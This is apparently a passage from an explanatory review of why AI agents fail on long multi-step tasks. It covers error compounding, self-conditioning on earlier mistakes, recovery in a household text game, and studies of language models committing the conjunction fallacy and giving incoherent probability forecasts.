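Agents succeed on every repeated attempt at a task much more often than their average success rate suggests, and retrying after a failure leads to success far less often. Anthropic's calculation for three attempts in a row therefore applies to an agent with a 75% chance of success on one particular task, not to one that averages 75% over a benchmark.

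Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model gives each task its own difficulty and each AI model its own ability. They still expected repeated runs by one AI model on one task to resemble each other more than independent runs would, since the AI model may, for instance, happen to know a library the task depends on. They therefore added a correlation between those runs to the statistical model.

A benchmark average is a poor forecast for most individual tasks, because the correct forecast for two thirds of the tasks in this range was close to 0% or 100%.

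### When the plan is already given

Knowing how long a task takes a human reveals little about what goes wrong during a run. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built a task that can be made longer without making any step harder. They gave a model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added that to a running total. The model only had to repeat these steps without error. It didn't need to plan, because each turn named the word to look up, and it didn't need outside knowledge, because the dictionary gave the numbers.

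The models, from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, first answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors, which means its accuracy averaged at most about 95.5% per turn. With a constant 99% accuracy, an agent's chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones that also started out nearly perfect, so single-step accuracy was a poor predictor of how many turns a model would last.

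Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an old mistake didn't automatically count again. They considered whether models do worse simply because their input gets longer or because it contains their own mistakes.

To separate these, they rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free record, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone does some harm. But the more wrong answers the record contained, the worse the models did. They call this *self-conditioning*. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way may continue an error-filled record with more errors. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2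 were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free record, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose.

Self-conditioning starts only after an agent has made a mistake, so it doesn't affect the hazard or the chance of a flawless run. It matters for tasks where an agent can still succeed after some mistakes, because it makes further mistakes more likely when the agent needs to recover.

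*Thinking*, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, removed the effect. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when the record held only wrong answers as when it held only correct ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because training by trial and error rewards a model for solving the task rather than for continuing the text, and because these models don't see their old reasoning and so approach each turn afresh. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Deleting old turns also helped models without thinking, but that works only in tasks where nothing but the latest total matters. Asking models to check their earlier work had mixed results because it used up context and the models made new arithmetic errors while checking.

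Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in one go. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words all at once and required the right sum at least 80% of the time. Large models that answered directly handled at most six words. With thinking, three models from 2025 handled far more: 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors are independent, GPT-5 made about one per 10,000 additions and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one per 540.

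### What extra text does to a long run

Software usually inserts reminders, search results and tool output between a real agent's steps. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested how such text affects Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, and scored several parts of each answer separately.

The model kept a ledger for 400 steps, each of which was easy on its own. For each record, it wrote how many records it had processed, copied a code in capitals, added two numbers and copied a random token. If the code had appeared before, the model had to mark the record as a duplicate instead.

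Without any extra text, the counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps over 20 runs. Errors in copying the code and adding stayed at roughly 0.4% to 0.5% per step, but duplicate recognition got worse, with its hazard rising from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. Seven of the 20 runs made their first duplicate error in the first half, and 12 of the remaining 13 made one in the second half. If the hazard had stayed at its first-half level, 42% of runs would have been expected to finish without a duplicate error (0.65 × 0.65), but only one of the 20 did.

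The job grew harder as the ledger filled up, so the rise doesn't show that the model got worse at the same job. Codes that repeated after 5 or 40 steps were no harder to spot late in the run than early. But only the second half contained codes that repeated after 150 or 300 steps, and the model missed 28 of those 160. It also marked new codes as duplicates 39 times in 3,740 chances in the second half, up from once in 3,860 in the first, perhaps because it had so many old codes to confuse them with. Agents' tasks probably often get harder in this way. For example, the tenth file an agent edits has to agree with the other nine.

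Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before every record. The counter, which had made no errors before, failed in all 20 runs, and in one set of runs 5,072 of 8,000 counter values were wrong. Performance on copying and adding showed no clear change. A list of the codes already seen, which was meant to help, cut the hazard for duplicates from 0.39% to 0.19% per step but also made the counter fail in all 20 runs.

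In a further test, Serval added 10 to one counter value in the model's record, and the model continued counting from the false number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true value came before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps. The same kind of reminder also prevented counter errors caused by irrelevant text, which occurred in 15 of 20 runs without it and in none of 20 with it.

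Qwen3-8B is small, and Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that thinking would help. But the experiment shows that an error rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. A developer who tested this model's counting without unrelated text would have found no errors, and would have had no reason to expect that adding a few lines of such text before each step would ruin it.

### Wrong steps in a household game

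ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house, lets an agent go back and fix mistakes, which the arithmetic and ledger tasks don't. A typical goal is to find an object, clean it and put it somewhere. Lin and colleagues ran two small open models on 134 of these games, several times each, with a limit of 50 steps per run. The game's built-in planner can calculate how many more actions the goal needs from any position, so they could label each step exactly. A step counted as wrong if it left the agent further from the goal.

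Lin and colleagues repeated each game, so they could measure whether steps depend on each other within the same game, where difficulty is fixed. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation between succeeding at a step and having succeeded at every earlier step was 0.035 within games and 0.079 across all games, so some of the dependence arises because some games are harder than others. The result depends heavily on what counts as success. Under a stricter definition, which required a step to make progress, the within-game correlation was 0.395. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.265 under the stricter definition and too small to distinguish from zero under the lenient one.

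This dependence made the naive product of the step averages too low, as Proposition 2 predicts for positive correlation. For Qwen, the product put the chance of taking 20 steps with none wrong at 49.0%, but the true figure was 62.2%. At 50 steps, the product gave 13.9% and the true figure was 27.4%. Successful runs mostly ended well before the limit, so the 50-step figures largely describe runs that were already going badly. Steps were much less correlated when Lin and colleagues had models answer four unrelated questions in a row. The correlation was close to zero in three of the four versions of that test and 0.089 in the other. Steps in the game depend on each other more, presumably because each one starts where the last one left the agent.

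What happened after the first wrong step was more striking.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 512 | 416 |
| Runs that reached the goal | 51% | 32% |
| Runs with at least one wrong step | 201 | 258 |
| Average position of the first wrong step | 35% of the way through | 20% of the way through |
| Of runs with a wrong step: got back to where they had been | 60% | 63% |
| Of runs with a wrong step: reached the goal | 10% | 8% |

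The agents took their first wrong step early and stated high confidence in it. Most later got back to a point where the planner's remaining route was as short as it had been before the mistake, but about nine in ten runs with a wrong step still failed. When the first wrong step came early, only 3% of Qwen's runs and 6% of Llama's reached the goal.

Lin and colleagues blame the step limit, because by the time an agent has undone its mistake, it has too few steps left. This explanation fits the results but may be incomplete. A wrong step is also a sign that the game is hard or that the agent is confused, and either would make failure more likely even with unlimited steps. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to make agents take wrong steps at random and see how many recover, or rerun the same games with a higher step limit.

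The same figures show that counting wrong steps misses many failures. Qwen failed in about 249 runs, and about 181 of those contained a wrong step. In the other 68 or so, more than a quarter of the failures, it never moved away from the goal but still didn't reach it. It presumably spent its steps on actions that changed nothing, such as looking again at a shelf it had already checked. Runs without a wrong step succeeded only about 78% of the time, so multiplying the chances of avoiding a wrong step at each point would still overestimate success.

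Long runs are often long because something has gone wrong. Qwen averaged 16 steps in the easiest type of game, where it succeeded 97% of the time, and 46 in the hardest, where it succeeded 14% of the time. Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern when an older Qwen model answered questions by searching for articles. It was right in 77% of the runs that took three steps and in 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. An agent can't use such figures before it starts, because it doesn't yet know how many steps it will take, but a high step count partway through is useful evidence that something has gone wrong.

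### Which early mistakes spread?

Some mistakes damage every step that follows. Sinha and colleagues looked for such mistakes in failed runs that other researchers had already annotated, from the agent benchmarks GAIA (questions for a general assistant), WebShop (a simulated online store) and ALFWorld. They estimate that in roughly 20% of the GAIA failures, 33% of the WebShop failures and 48% of the ALFWorld failures, the agent kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake until it failed.

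The mistakes that spread were mostly errors in the agent's beliefs about its situation. Some agents relied on their own earlier output and misjudged their progress. Others noticed that something had failed but blamed the wrong cause, and then planned around it. In one ALFWorld run, the agent's early notes left out which objects it had visited and what it had found there, and so did all its later notes. In a WebShop run, the agent got stuck in a loop of rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

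Whether a first mistake ruins a run depends partly on whether the agent's surroundings expose it. An agent that opens the wrong cupboard while looking for a mug sees at once that the mug isn't there. But if it has recorded the wrong cupboard as searched, it may see nothing that reveals the error. Similarly, the ledger's counter went uncorrected until Serval supplied the true value.

The percentages are rough because, as Sinha and colleagues point out, whether a step was correct is often a matter of judgment in these benchmarks. They also read only failed runs, so their figures don't show how many agents made the same early mistakes and still succeeded.

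## Do language models commit the conjunction fallacy?

An agent breaks the conjunction rule when it gives a whole plan a higher chance of success than one of the plan's necessary steps. Psychologists showed decades ago that people often break this rule, and researchers have since tested language models on the best-known puzzle from that work.

### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a fictional woman named Linda to 142 students. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second option. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't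 be more probable. Judging a conjunction more probable than one of its parts is the *conjunction fallacy*.

Tversky and Kahneman thought people judge how well Linda fits each description instead of estimating how many women fit it. When they left out the personality sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the conjunction rule. Their attempts to make the rule easier to notice had mixed success.

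| Version of the question | Share who broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 85% |
| Rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 82% |
| Same scale, but "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
| Choose a statement for an imaginary $10 bet | 56% |
| Nine-point scale, graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |

People who knew probability theory still made this error when the two statements were less obviously related. In a list of eight statements about Linda, 85% of doctoral students in decision science ranked "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". In interviews, students without statistics training usually accepted the conjunction rule in general but didn't see that it settled the question about Linda.

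### Stories, causes and plans

One step of a plan usually makes the next one possible, whereas Linda's politics don't cause her to work in a bank. People also commit the conjunction fallacy when one thing makes the other more likely. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a Mr. F., picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 29% when the question combined Mr. F.'s heart attack with the age of a different, unrelated man.

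Professional forecasters also committed the conjunction fallacy. At a conference in 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would be suspended. The typical estimates were 0.14% and 0.47%, so the second group gave the narrower event more than three times the probability.

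Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to ask how likely the effect is *given* the cause, and then stay too close to that answer. In terms of the chain rule, people start from P(B | A) and forget to multiply by P(A), or don't reduce the number enough. Suppose the login-bug agent finds the right file only 80% of the time. It would make this mistake if it put its chance of fixing the bug at 90% because its edits usually work once it has found the right file.

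People also overrate conjunctions that have no story attached. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel reported an experiment in which people chose between bets on coloured marbles. One bet paid if a single marble drawn from a bag that was 50% red was red. Another paid if seven draws in a row from a bag that was 90% red were all red, with the marble put back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although the chance of winning was only 0.9⁷, or about 48%. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which had a 52% chance of winning. People seem to start from the 90% or the 10% and adjust too little for the number of draws.

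A plan's success resembles the seven draws from the mostly red bag, and its failure resembles the bet on at least one red marble from the other bag. Tversky and Kahneman cite this work and warn that judging by scenarios makes a plan's success seem more likely than an equally probable failure that could happen in many ways, each of them unlikely.

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, offers a more general account. It holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Unpacking a description into specific possibilities tends to raise its judged probability, because each possibility brings to mind evidence that the general description didn't. A developer might give "the agent fails" a 20% chance but give a higher chance to "the agent opens the wrong file, makes the wrong edit,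 breaks another page or fails in some other way". If language models share this tendency, an agent's estimate could depend on whether it had just listed the steps to success or the ways to fail.

### Did people misunderstand the question?

The main objection is that the students answered a different question from the one the experimenters meant. *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) points out that "probable" can mean "plausible" or "credible" in everyday speech. Listeners also normally assume that what they hear is relevant, and Linda's life story would be irrelevant to a purely mathematical question, because the answer would be the same for anyone. So a sensible listener may conclude that the experimenter is asking which statement fits the story better, and choose the feminist bank teller.

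To check, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the rule. They then asked the students to explain "probability" to someone who didn't know the word. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who broke the rule gave no mathematical ones. But the sample is small, and the students explained the word after answering, so some may have picked a meaning that justified their answer.

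A related objection is that people take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist" when they see it next to the longer option. That probably explains some of the errors, since the "whether or not" wording reduced them, but it can't explain all of them. When Tversky and Kahneman gave doctors similar problems about symptoms, the doctors broke the rule 91% of the time on average. Of the 62 doctors they asked directly, 60 said they had not taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one.

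Tversky and Kahneman also ran a test that used neither "and" nor "probable". They showed students a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered $25 if a sequence of the student's choice appeared somewhere in 20 rolls. One choice was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one. Its chance of starting on any given roll is about 0.5%, compared with about 0.8% for the shorter one. Yet 65% of the students who played for real money chose the longer sequence, presumably because the extra green makes it look more like what the die would produce.

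Misreading probably inflates the error rate on the Linda problem, but people also make the error when there is little to misread. Misreading may also inflate the error rate of language models, which learned the word "probable" from text that uses it in both ways. A bet or a numerical estimate is therefore better evidence of the fallacy than a choice of the "more likely" statement.

### Early chatbots and a famous puzzle

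The Linda problem and its solution were already widely available online when researchers gave it to chatbots, so both were presumably in the chatbots' training data. *Analyzing Large language models chatbots* (Peruchini and Teixeira, 2024) therefore introduces a new puzzle with the same logic. Mary is a 22-year-old science student who is vegetarian, jogs and has three dogs. Is she more likely to be a waitress, or a waitress who is active in the environmental cause?

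The free versions of ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini received both puzzles in April 2024, in a short form with two options and a long form with eight to rank. Every prompt described the task as a probability test. The table shows how often each chatbot ranked the single claim as more likely than the conjunction, out of 68 conversations per version.

| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Linda, two options | 98.5% | 92.6% |
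| Mary, two options | 42.6% | 58.8% |
| Linda, eight options | 55.9% | 16.2% |
| Mary, eight options | 26.5% | 41.2% |

ChatGPT-3.5 mentioned the conjunction rule or the fallacy in 98.5% of conversations about the short Linda problem, but never in those about Mary. Testing only the short Linda problem would therefore have suggested that the model understood the rule. Even its correct answers about Mary often came with bad reasons, such as that waitressing is a common job. Its explanation agreed with probability theory in only 19.1% of the short Mary conversations.

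Recognising the puzzle didn't always help, either. Gemini did worse on Linda than on Mary when ranking eight options. In one conversation it called the problem a classic example of the conjunction fallacy and still chose the conjunction, like the students who accepted the rule but didn't apply it to Linda.

Gemini chose the conjunction in only about 9% of its answers to the short Mary problem, so its low score there greatly exaggerates how often it committed the fallacy. Another 32.4% of its answers were inconclusive, often because it called the two options equally probable. That is unlikely to be true, but the conjunction rule allows it.

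A famous puzzle can also hide the opposite error. A model that has learned to pick the shorter option whenever a question looks like the Linda problem will pass every standard version, including new ones such as Mary. A good control would offer a longer option that doesn't contain the shorter one. For example, Linda is probably more likely to own a phone and a winter coat than to be a bank teller, so a model that still chose "bank teller" would be following the form of the puzzle.

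### How much does the wording matter?

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) generated hundreds of new problems for *A Peek into Token Bias* and changed parts of them that shouldn't affect the answer. In one comparison, the longer of the two answer options added either a detail that fitted the story or an irrelevant one. For example, one problem describes Kai as a community leader who is passionate about his cultural heritage. The model must choose whether he is more likely to be a law enforcement worker, or a law enforcement worker who also takes part in cultural preservation. In the changed version, the added detail is that he learns the ukulele.

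They tested nine models on 400 such pairs and counted the pairs in which a model solved only one version. These counts give a minimum error rate. Given the question alone, GPT-4o solved only the version with the irrelevant detail in 360 pairs, so it got at least 90% of the problems with a fitting detail wrong.

| Prompt given to GPT-4o | Solved only with the fitting detail | Solved only with the irrelevant detail | Error rate with the fitting detail |
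|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 5 | 360 | at least 90% |
| "Let us think step by step" | 3 | 281 | at least 70% |
| One solved example | 0 | 33 | at least 8% |
| Three solved examples | 0 | 1 | close to 0% |
| Three solved examples, step by step | 3 | 72 | at least 18% |

The fitting detail led the models into error, as it does people. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on superficial patterns rather than genuine reasoning. The effect of the examples suggests another explanation for part of the result. Three solved problems can hardly have taught GPT-4o probability theory, but they could have shown it that "more likely" was meant mathematically, which is what Hertwig and Gigerenzer's objection would predict.

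The wording of the problems could cause such a misunderstanding. Three quarters of them join the two claims with "to", "because" or "so that" instead of "and". In one, the reader must judge whether a hungry woman with an empty fridge is more likely to buy food, or to buy food because she found nothing to eat at home. The longer option is logically narrower, but it also explains her behaviour, so a reader might well think the task is to choose the better explanation.

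Another test kept the problems the same and changed the solved example in the prompt. Of 500 problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 110 only when the example was the original Linda problem, and 13 only when it was a replacement about a man named Bob. For Llama 3 70B, the counts were 253 and 18. GPT-4o showed no significant difference unless the prompt also told it to think step by step. Jiang and colleagues attribute the effect to the name "Linda".

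But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the name, because the Bob problem also has a new story, asks which option is "more possible", and puts the conjunction first. Most of the test problems, as the paper describes them, have the correct option first, as the Linda problem does. A model that copied the position of the correct answer would therefore also have done better after the Linda problem than after the Bob problem.

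Replacing famous names in the problems had a weaker effect. Models tended to do better when, for instance, "Lauren" replaced "Taylor Swift", but the difference was statistically significant in only 19 of the 54 combinations of model and prompt.

### Replacing the suggestive words

If a stereotype causes the error, the error should disappear when the stereotype is removed. *Meaningless is better* (Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr, 2024) tested this with a puzzle that Gaurav Suri and colleagues had written for GPT-3.5. In the puzzle, a woman with long hair and a colourful coat sits reading in a café, and the model has to judge whether she is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read.

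GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B each chose the artist who likes to read in all 20 runs. Gemini chose her once and declined to choose in its other 19 runs, so none of the 80 runs produced a correct answer. Chadimová and colleagues then replaced the suggestive words with meaningless strings, so the options became "X is b321" and "X is b321 who likes to 4l5i". In one version, the prompt also described the hidden words neutrally, for example as "a location".

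| Correct answers out of 10 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings with neutral descriptions | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Strings alone | 3 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The models answered 27 of the 80 masked puzzles correctly, compared with none of the unmasked versions. But the stereotype can't have been the only cause of the errors, since the models still gave 53 wrong answers when the words meant nothing. Gemini explained one of its errors by saying that the extra string suggested a more specific detail and was therefore more likely, but under the conjunction rule an added detail can never make a statement more likely. A model that understood the rule would have given the same answer to both versions. The large swings for GPT-4 and Gemini also show that results from one wording are a poor guide to results from another.

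The café puzzle is a weak test of how serious these errors are. A woman who is reading in a café very probably likes to read. If 98% of artists reading in a café do, then "artist who likes to read" is only 2% less likely than "artist" in relative terms. Choosing it breaks the rule, but a forecast based on that choice would be almost exactly right. A test that records only which option a model chose can't distinguish this small error from a large one.

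### What happened with reasoning models?

Chadimová and colleagues also gave the original café puzzle to two early reasoning models, which have built-in thinking. Gemini 2 Flash Thinking was right in all ten runs and OpenAI's o3-mini in six. When the same description was given as a table, Gemini 2 Flash Thinking was right ten times and o3-mini three times. Their predecessors, Gemini and GPT-4, were never right on the original version, so thinking helped, though not reliably for o3-mini.

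These numbers are small. Even ten correct answers in a row are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 26% on that one puzzle, and they provide little evidence about other puzzles. The models are also old, and Jiang and colleagues found that telling an ordinary model to think step by step can have different effects depending on the rest of the prompt. The error rates from 2024 are therefore not a reliable guide to how current agents perform.

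None of these puzzles required a probability as an answer, and none combined more than two claims. Matta and colleagues did ask for numbers when they tested the chain rule in 2026, but their questions also combined only two facts. A twenty-step plan is much harder, because an agent can't get the plan's probability right just by noticing that one option contains another.

### Probabilities that should cancel out

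Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 for numerical probabilities. The questions covered 24 pairs of events in 2025. Half were about the weather on a random day in England, such as "rainy" and "cold", and half were about politics and society. For each pair, the models estimated the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of one without the other. They answered each question separately, so they couldn't see that one event, such as "rainy", included another, such as "rainy and cold".

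If the answers are coherent, certain sums of them must equal zero. Here are two of the eight sums that Zhu and Griffiths used:

Z₁ = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Z₃ = P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The identity for Z₃ holds because a day that is rainy or cold is either rainy, or cold without rain. In this invented example, 50% of days are rainy, 40% are cold and 25% are both rainy and cold. The numbers in the middle column follow the rules of probability. The right-hand column shows a model's estimates, each a fifth of the way from the number in the middle column towards 50%.

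| | Coherent | Pulled towards 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy | 50% | 50% |
| Cold | 40% | 42% |
| Rainy and cold | 25% | 30% |
| Rainy or cold | 65% | 62% |
| Cold and not rainy | 15% | 22% |
| Z₁ | 0 | 0 |
| Z₃ | 0 | +0.10 |

The pull cancels out in Z₁, which adds two probabilities and subtracts two, but not in Z₃, which adds two and subtracts only one. In this example, a sum with two more additions than subtractions would be off by 0.20.

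In people's answers, sums like Z₁ average about zero, sums like Z₃ are too high, and sums with two extra additions are about twice as far off. Zhu and Griffiths found the same pattern in all four models. Larger models' sums were closer to zero, but no model was fully coherent. They also asked each question five times, and the models' answers varied most when their average was near 50%, as people's do.

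A check that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 100%, like the one Li and colleagues used, would miss this bias. A model that moves 80% down to 74% and 20% up to 26% would still pass. Passing one coherence test is therefore weak evidence that a model is coherent in general.

### Noise or a cautious prior?

Psychologists have two main explanations for the human pattern, and both assume that people estimate a probability by calling examples to mind. Someone might, for instance, imagine several days in England and count how many are rainy. If they counted without error, the share of rainy days would average θ, the share implied by their underlying beliefs.

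The *noise* explanation says that people sometimes misread an example. If they count a rainy day as dry, or a dry day as rainy, with probability d, their average estimate is

θ(1 − d) + (1 − θ)d = (1 − 2d)θ + d

The *Bayesian sampler* explanation says that people count correctly but know that a few examples can mislead, so they combine the count with a prior expectation. With N examples and a prior of strength β centred on 50%, the average estimate is

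(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With eight examples and β = 1, this means adding one imaginary rainy day and one imaginary dry day to the count. Someone who recalled eight rainy days out of eight would estimate a 90% chance of rain instead of 100%.

The two explanations can give the same formula. An error rate of d = 0.1 and a prior of β = 1 with eight examples both give 0.8θ + 0.1, the rule behind the right-hand column of the weather table. Average answers therefore can't distinguish between the explanations, and Zhu and Griffiths say their data don't do so for language models either. They favour the Bayesian sampler because, under certain assumptions, predicting the next word is mathematically equivalent to a form of Bayesian inference. They acknowledge that those assumptions may not strictly hold for language models, so their argument is more an analogy than a test.

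The explanations do make different predictions about what happens when a model considers more examples. Under the noise explanation, the estimate becomes steadier but the pull towards 50% doesn't change, provided the noise per example stays the same. Under the Bayesian sampler, the pull weakens. Researchers could test this by letting a model think for longer, although longer thinking might also reduce the noise.

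In the simple form above, neither version makes the average estimate for "A and B" higher than the one for A, because an equal pull on both numbers brings them closer together but keeps them in order. Random variation between answers could reverse the order, as could a stronger pull on the more complicated question. If Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller and a 4% chance of being a feminist bank teller, the rule above turns these into 14% and 13.2%. If the estimate for the conjunction moved halfway to 50% instead, it would be 27%.

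A pull towards 50% would make an agent overestimate a long plan's chance of success if it estimated the whole plan directly, but underestimate it if it estimated each step and multiplied. For example, a plan of twenty independent steps with a 90% chance each succeeds 12% of the time. A pull that raised the direct estimate to about 20% would lower the estimate for each step to about 82%, and multiplying those gives about 2%. So the bias that Zhu and Griffiths found doesn't by itself imply that agents will be overconfident about long plans.

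### From Linda to a twenty-step plan

An agent can obey the conjunction rule and still badly misjudge a plan's chance of success. For the earlier plan of twenty independent steps at 95% each, an estimate of 94% obeys the rule, although the true chance is 36%. The Linda problem tests whether a model lowers its probability estimate when someone adds a claim, but planning requires the model to lower it by the right amount.

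A developer learns somewhat more from a failure on the Linda problem, because it suggests that adding plausible detail can raise a model's probability estimate when it should lower it. Agents routinely write plans with this kind of detail. A proposal to fix the login bug by adding a check to one function, updating two tests and restarting the server sounds more convincing than "fix the login bug", but it is only one way to fix the bug.

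However, a detailed plan can be real evidence that the agent knows what to do. An agent may be right to raise its estimate of fixing the bug from 60% to 80% after working out a plan. Given the same information, though, it can't coherently rate fixing the bug *by that plan* as more likely than fixing it *in any way*. A test could ask an agent for both probabilities at the same moment, then compare the answers with how often each outcome happened.

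## Are model forecasts of combined events consistent and accurate?

Training data may include the Linda problem and its solution, but it can't include the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet. Researchers can also check right away whether a model's forecasts of real events are consistent with each other, and check their accuracy once the outcomes are known.

### Questions whose answers must agree

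*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) starts with three sets of yes-or-no questions. The first has 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where people forecast public events. Language models wrote the other two sets, which have 2,621 questions based on news articles and 900 about events up to 2028.

They then built groups of related questions. A language model rated possible pairs for relevance, and they kept only the highest-rated ones, to avoid unrelated pairs such as an election and a weightlifting record. GPT-4o wrote each combination as an ordinary question. One was whether the United States will pass a federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management and Canada will adopt a national AI policy, both before 2028. The forecasting model answered every question separately, so it couldn't adjust one answer to fit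 another.

Paleka and colleagues ran ten checks, some similar to the identities Zhu and Griffiths used. Two matter most for plans. The first tests whether the forecast for "A and B" lies within the Fréchet bounds set by the forecasts for A and for B. The second tests whether the forecasts for A, for B given A, and for "A and B" obey the chain rule.

The second check is stricter than the first because it allows only one answer instead of a range. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the first but fails the second, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. A longer version of the second check links three events.

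### How to profit from an inconsistent forecaster

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates this year, a 50% chance that house prices will rise if it does, and a 40% chance of both. These forecasts obey the conjunction rule, because 40% is less than 60%. But by the chain rule the chance of both should be 0.60 × 0.50, or 30%.

If the model had to trade at its own prices, a bettor could make money from this mistake with three trades:

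- Sell the model a bet on both events for $0.40. The bettor pays out $1 if both happen.
- Buy a conditional bet on house prices for $0.50. It pays $1 if the bank cuts rates and prices rise, and nothing if the bank cuts rates and prices don't rise. If the bank doesn't cut rates, the bettor gets the $0.50 back.
- Buy half a bet on the rate cut for $0.30. It pays $0.50 if the bank cuts rates.

| Bettor's gain | Cut, prices rise | Cut, prices don't rise | No cut |
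|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on both (sold) | −$0.60 | +$0.40 | +$0.40 |
| Conditional bet (bought) | +$0.50 | −$0.50 | $0 |
| Half a bet on the cut (bought) | +$0.20 | +$0.20 | −$0.30 |
| **Total** | **+$0.10** | **+$0.10** | **+$0.10** |

The bettor gains ten cents whatever happens, without knowing anything about interest rates or house prices. The gain is the difference between the model's 40% and the 30% that the chain rule requires. If the model had given the combination too low a probability, the bettor could have profited by reversing all three trades.

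A bettor could repeat these trades forever if the prices never changed. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market whose prices move as the bettor trades, and use the largest profit the bettor can guarantee as the inconsistency score. If a is the forecast for A, b the forecast for B given A, and c the forecast for both, the score on the chain-rule check is

V = −2 ln(√(abc) + √((1 − ab)(1 − c)))

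V is zero when c equals ab, and it is 0.011 in the interest-rate example. A group of questions fails if its score is 0.01 or more, which is about the score for giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. Those two forecasts add up to 110%, ten points away from the correct total of 100%. The same gap produces a higher score when forecasts are near 0% or 100%. For example, forecasts of 89% for an event and 1% for its opposite add up to 90%, and their score is 0.057.

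### How often do models contradict themselves?

The table shows the share of question groups that failed. GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, answered the news questions. GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning and answered the questions about events up to 2028.

| Check | GPT-4o-mini | o1-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds on "A and B" | 20% | 23% | 23% |
| Chain rule, two events | 88% | 66% | 66% |
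| Chain rule, three events | 85% | 54% | 65% |
| An event and its opposite | 43% | 52% | 49% |
| The same question reworded | 27% | 53% | 37% |

The models stayed within the bounds on "A and B" most of the time but usually broke the chain rule. On the questions from Metaculus and Manifold, o1-mini did better on the chain rule but still failed 41% of the groups. Adding a third event didn't raise the failure rate.

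The average chain-rule score on the news questions was 0.062 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.07 for o1-mini. A forecaster that answered 50% to every question would score 0.069, so by this measure the two models were about as inconsistent as that forecaster.

Some of these failures probably come from sensitivity to wording rather than trouble with conjunctions. o1-mini failed more than half of the rewording checks, in which both questions mean the same thing. A model whose answers change that much between wordings will often break the chain rule even if it understands conjunctions perfectly. The scores also don't record the direction of an error, so they can't show whether models overestimate the probability of combined events, as people do in the Linda problem, or underestimate it.

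These models date from 2024. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about newer ones. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, takes live questions from Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Some questions have mutually exclusive outcomes, such as which team will win a championship. Others form a logical chain in which each claim implies the next. For example, a candidate who wins by at least five points also wins by at least one, so the second claim can't be less likely than the first. Yang and colleagues found that most models handled both structures correctly, and they call this ability "largely mature".

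Prophet Arena makes consistency easier, though. A model forecasts all the questions about an event from the same briefing, which includes recent news and current market prices, so it can probably compare its answers or stay close to prices that traders have already made roughly consistent. A logical chain also tests only whether the forecasts are in the right order, which a model can get right without being able to multiply probabilities.

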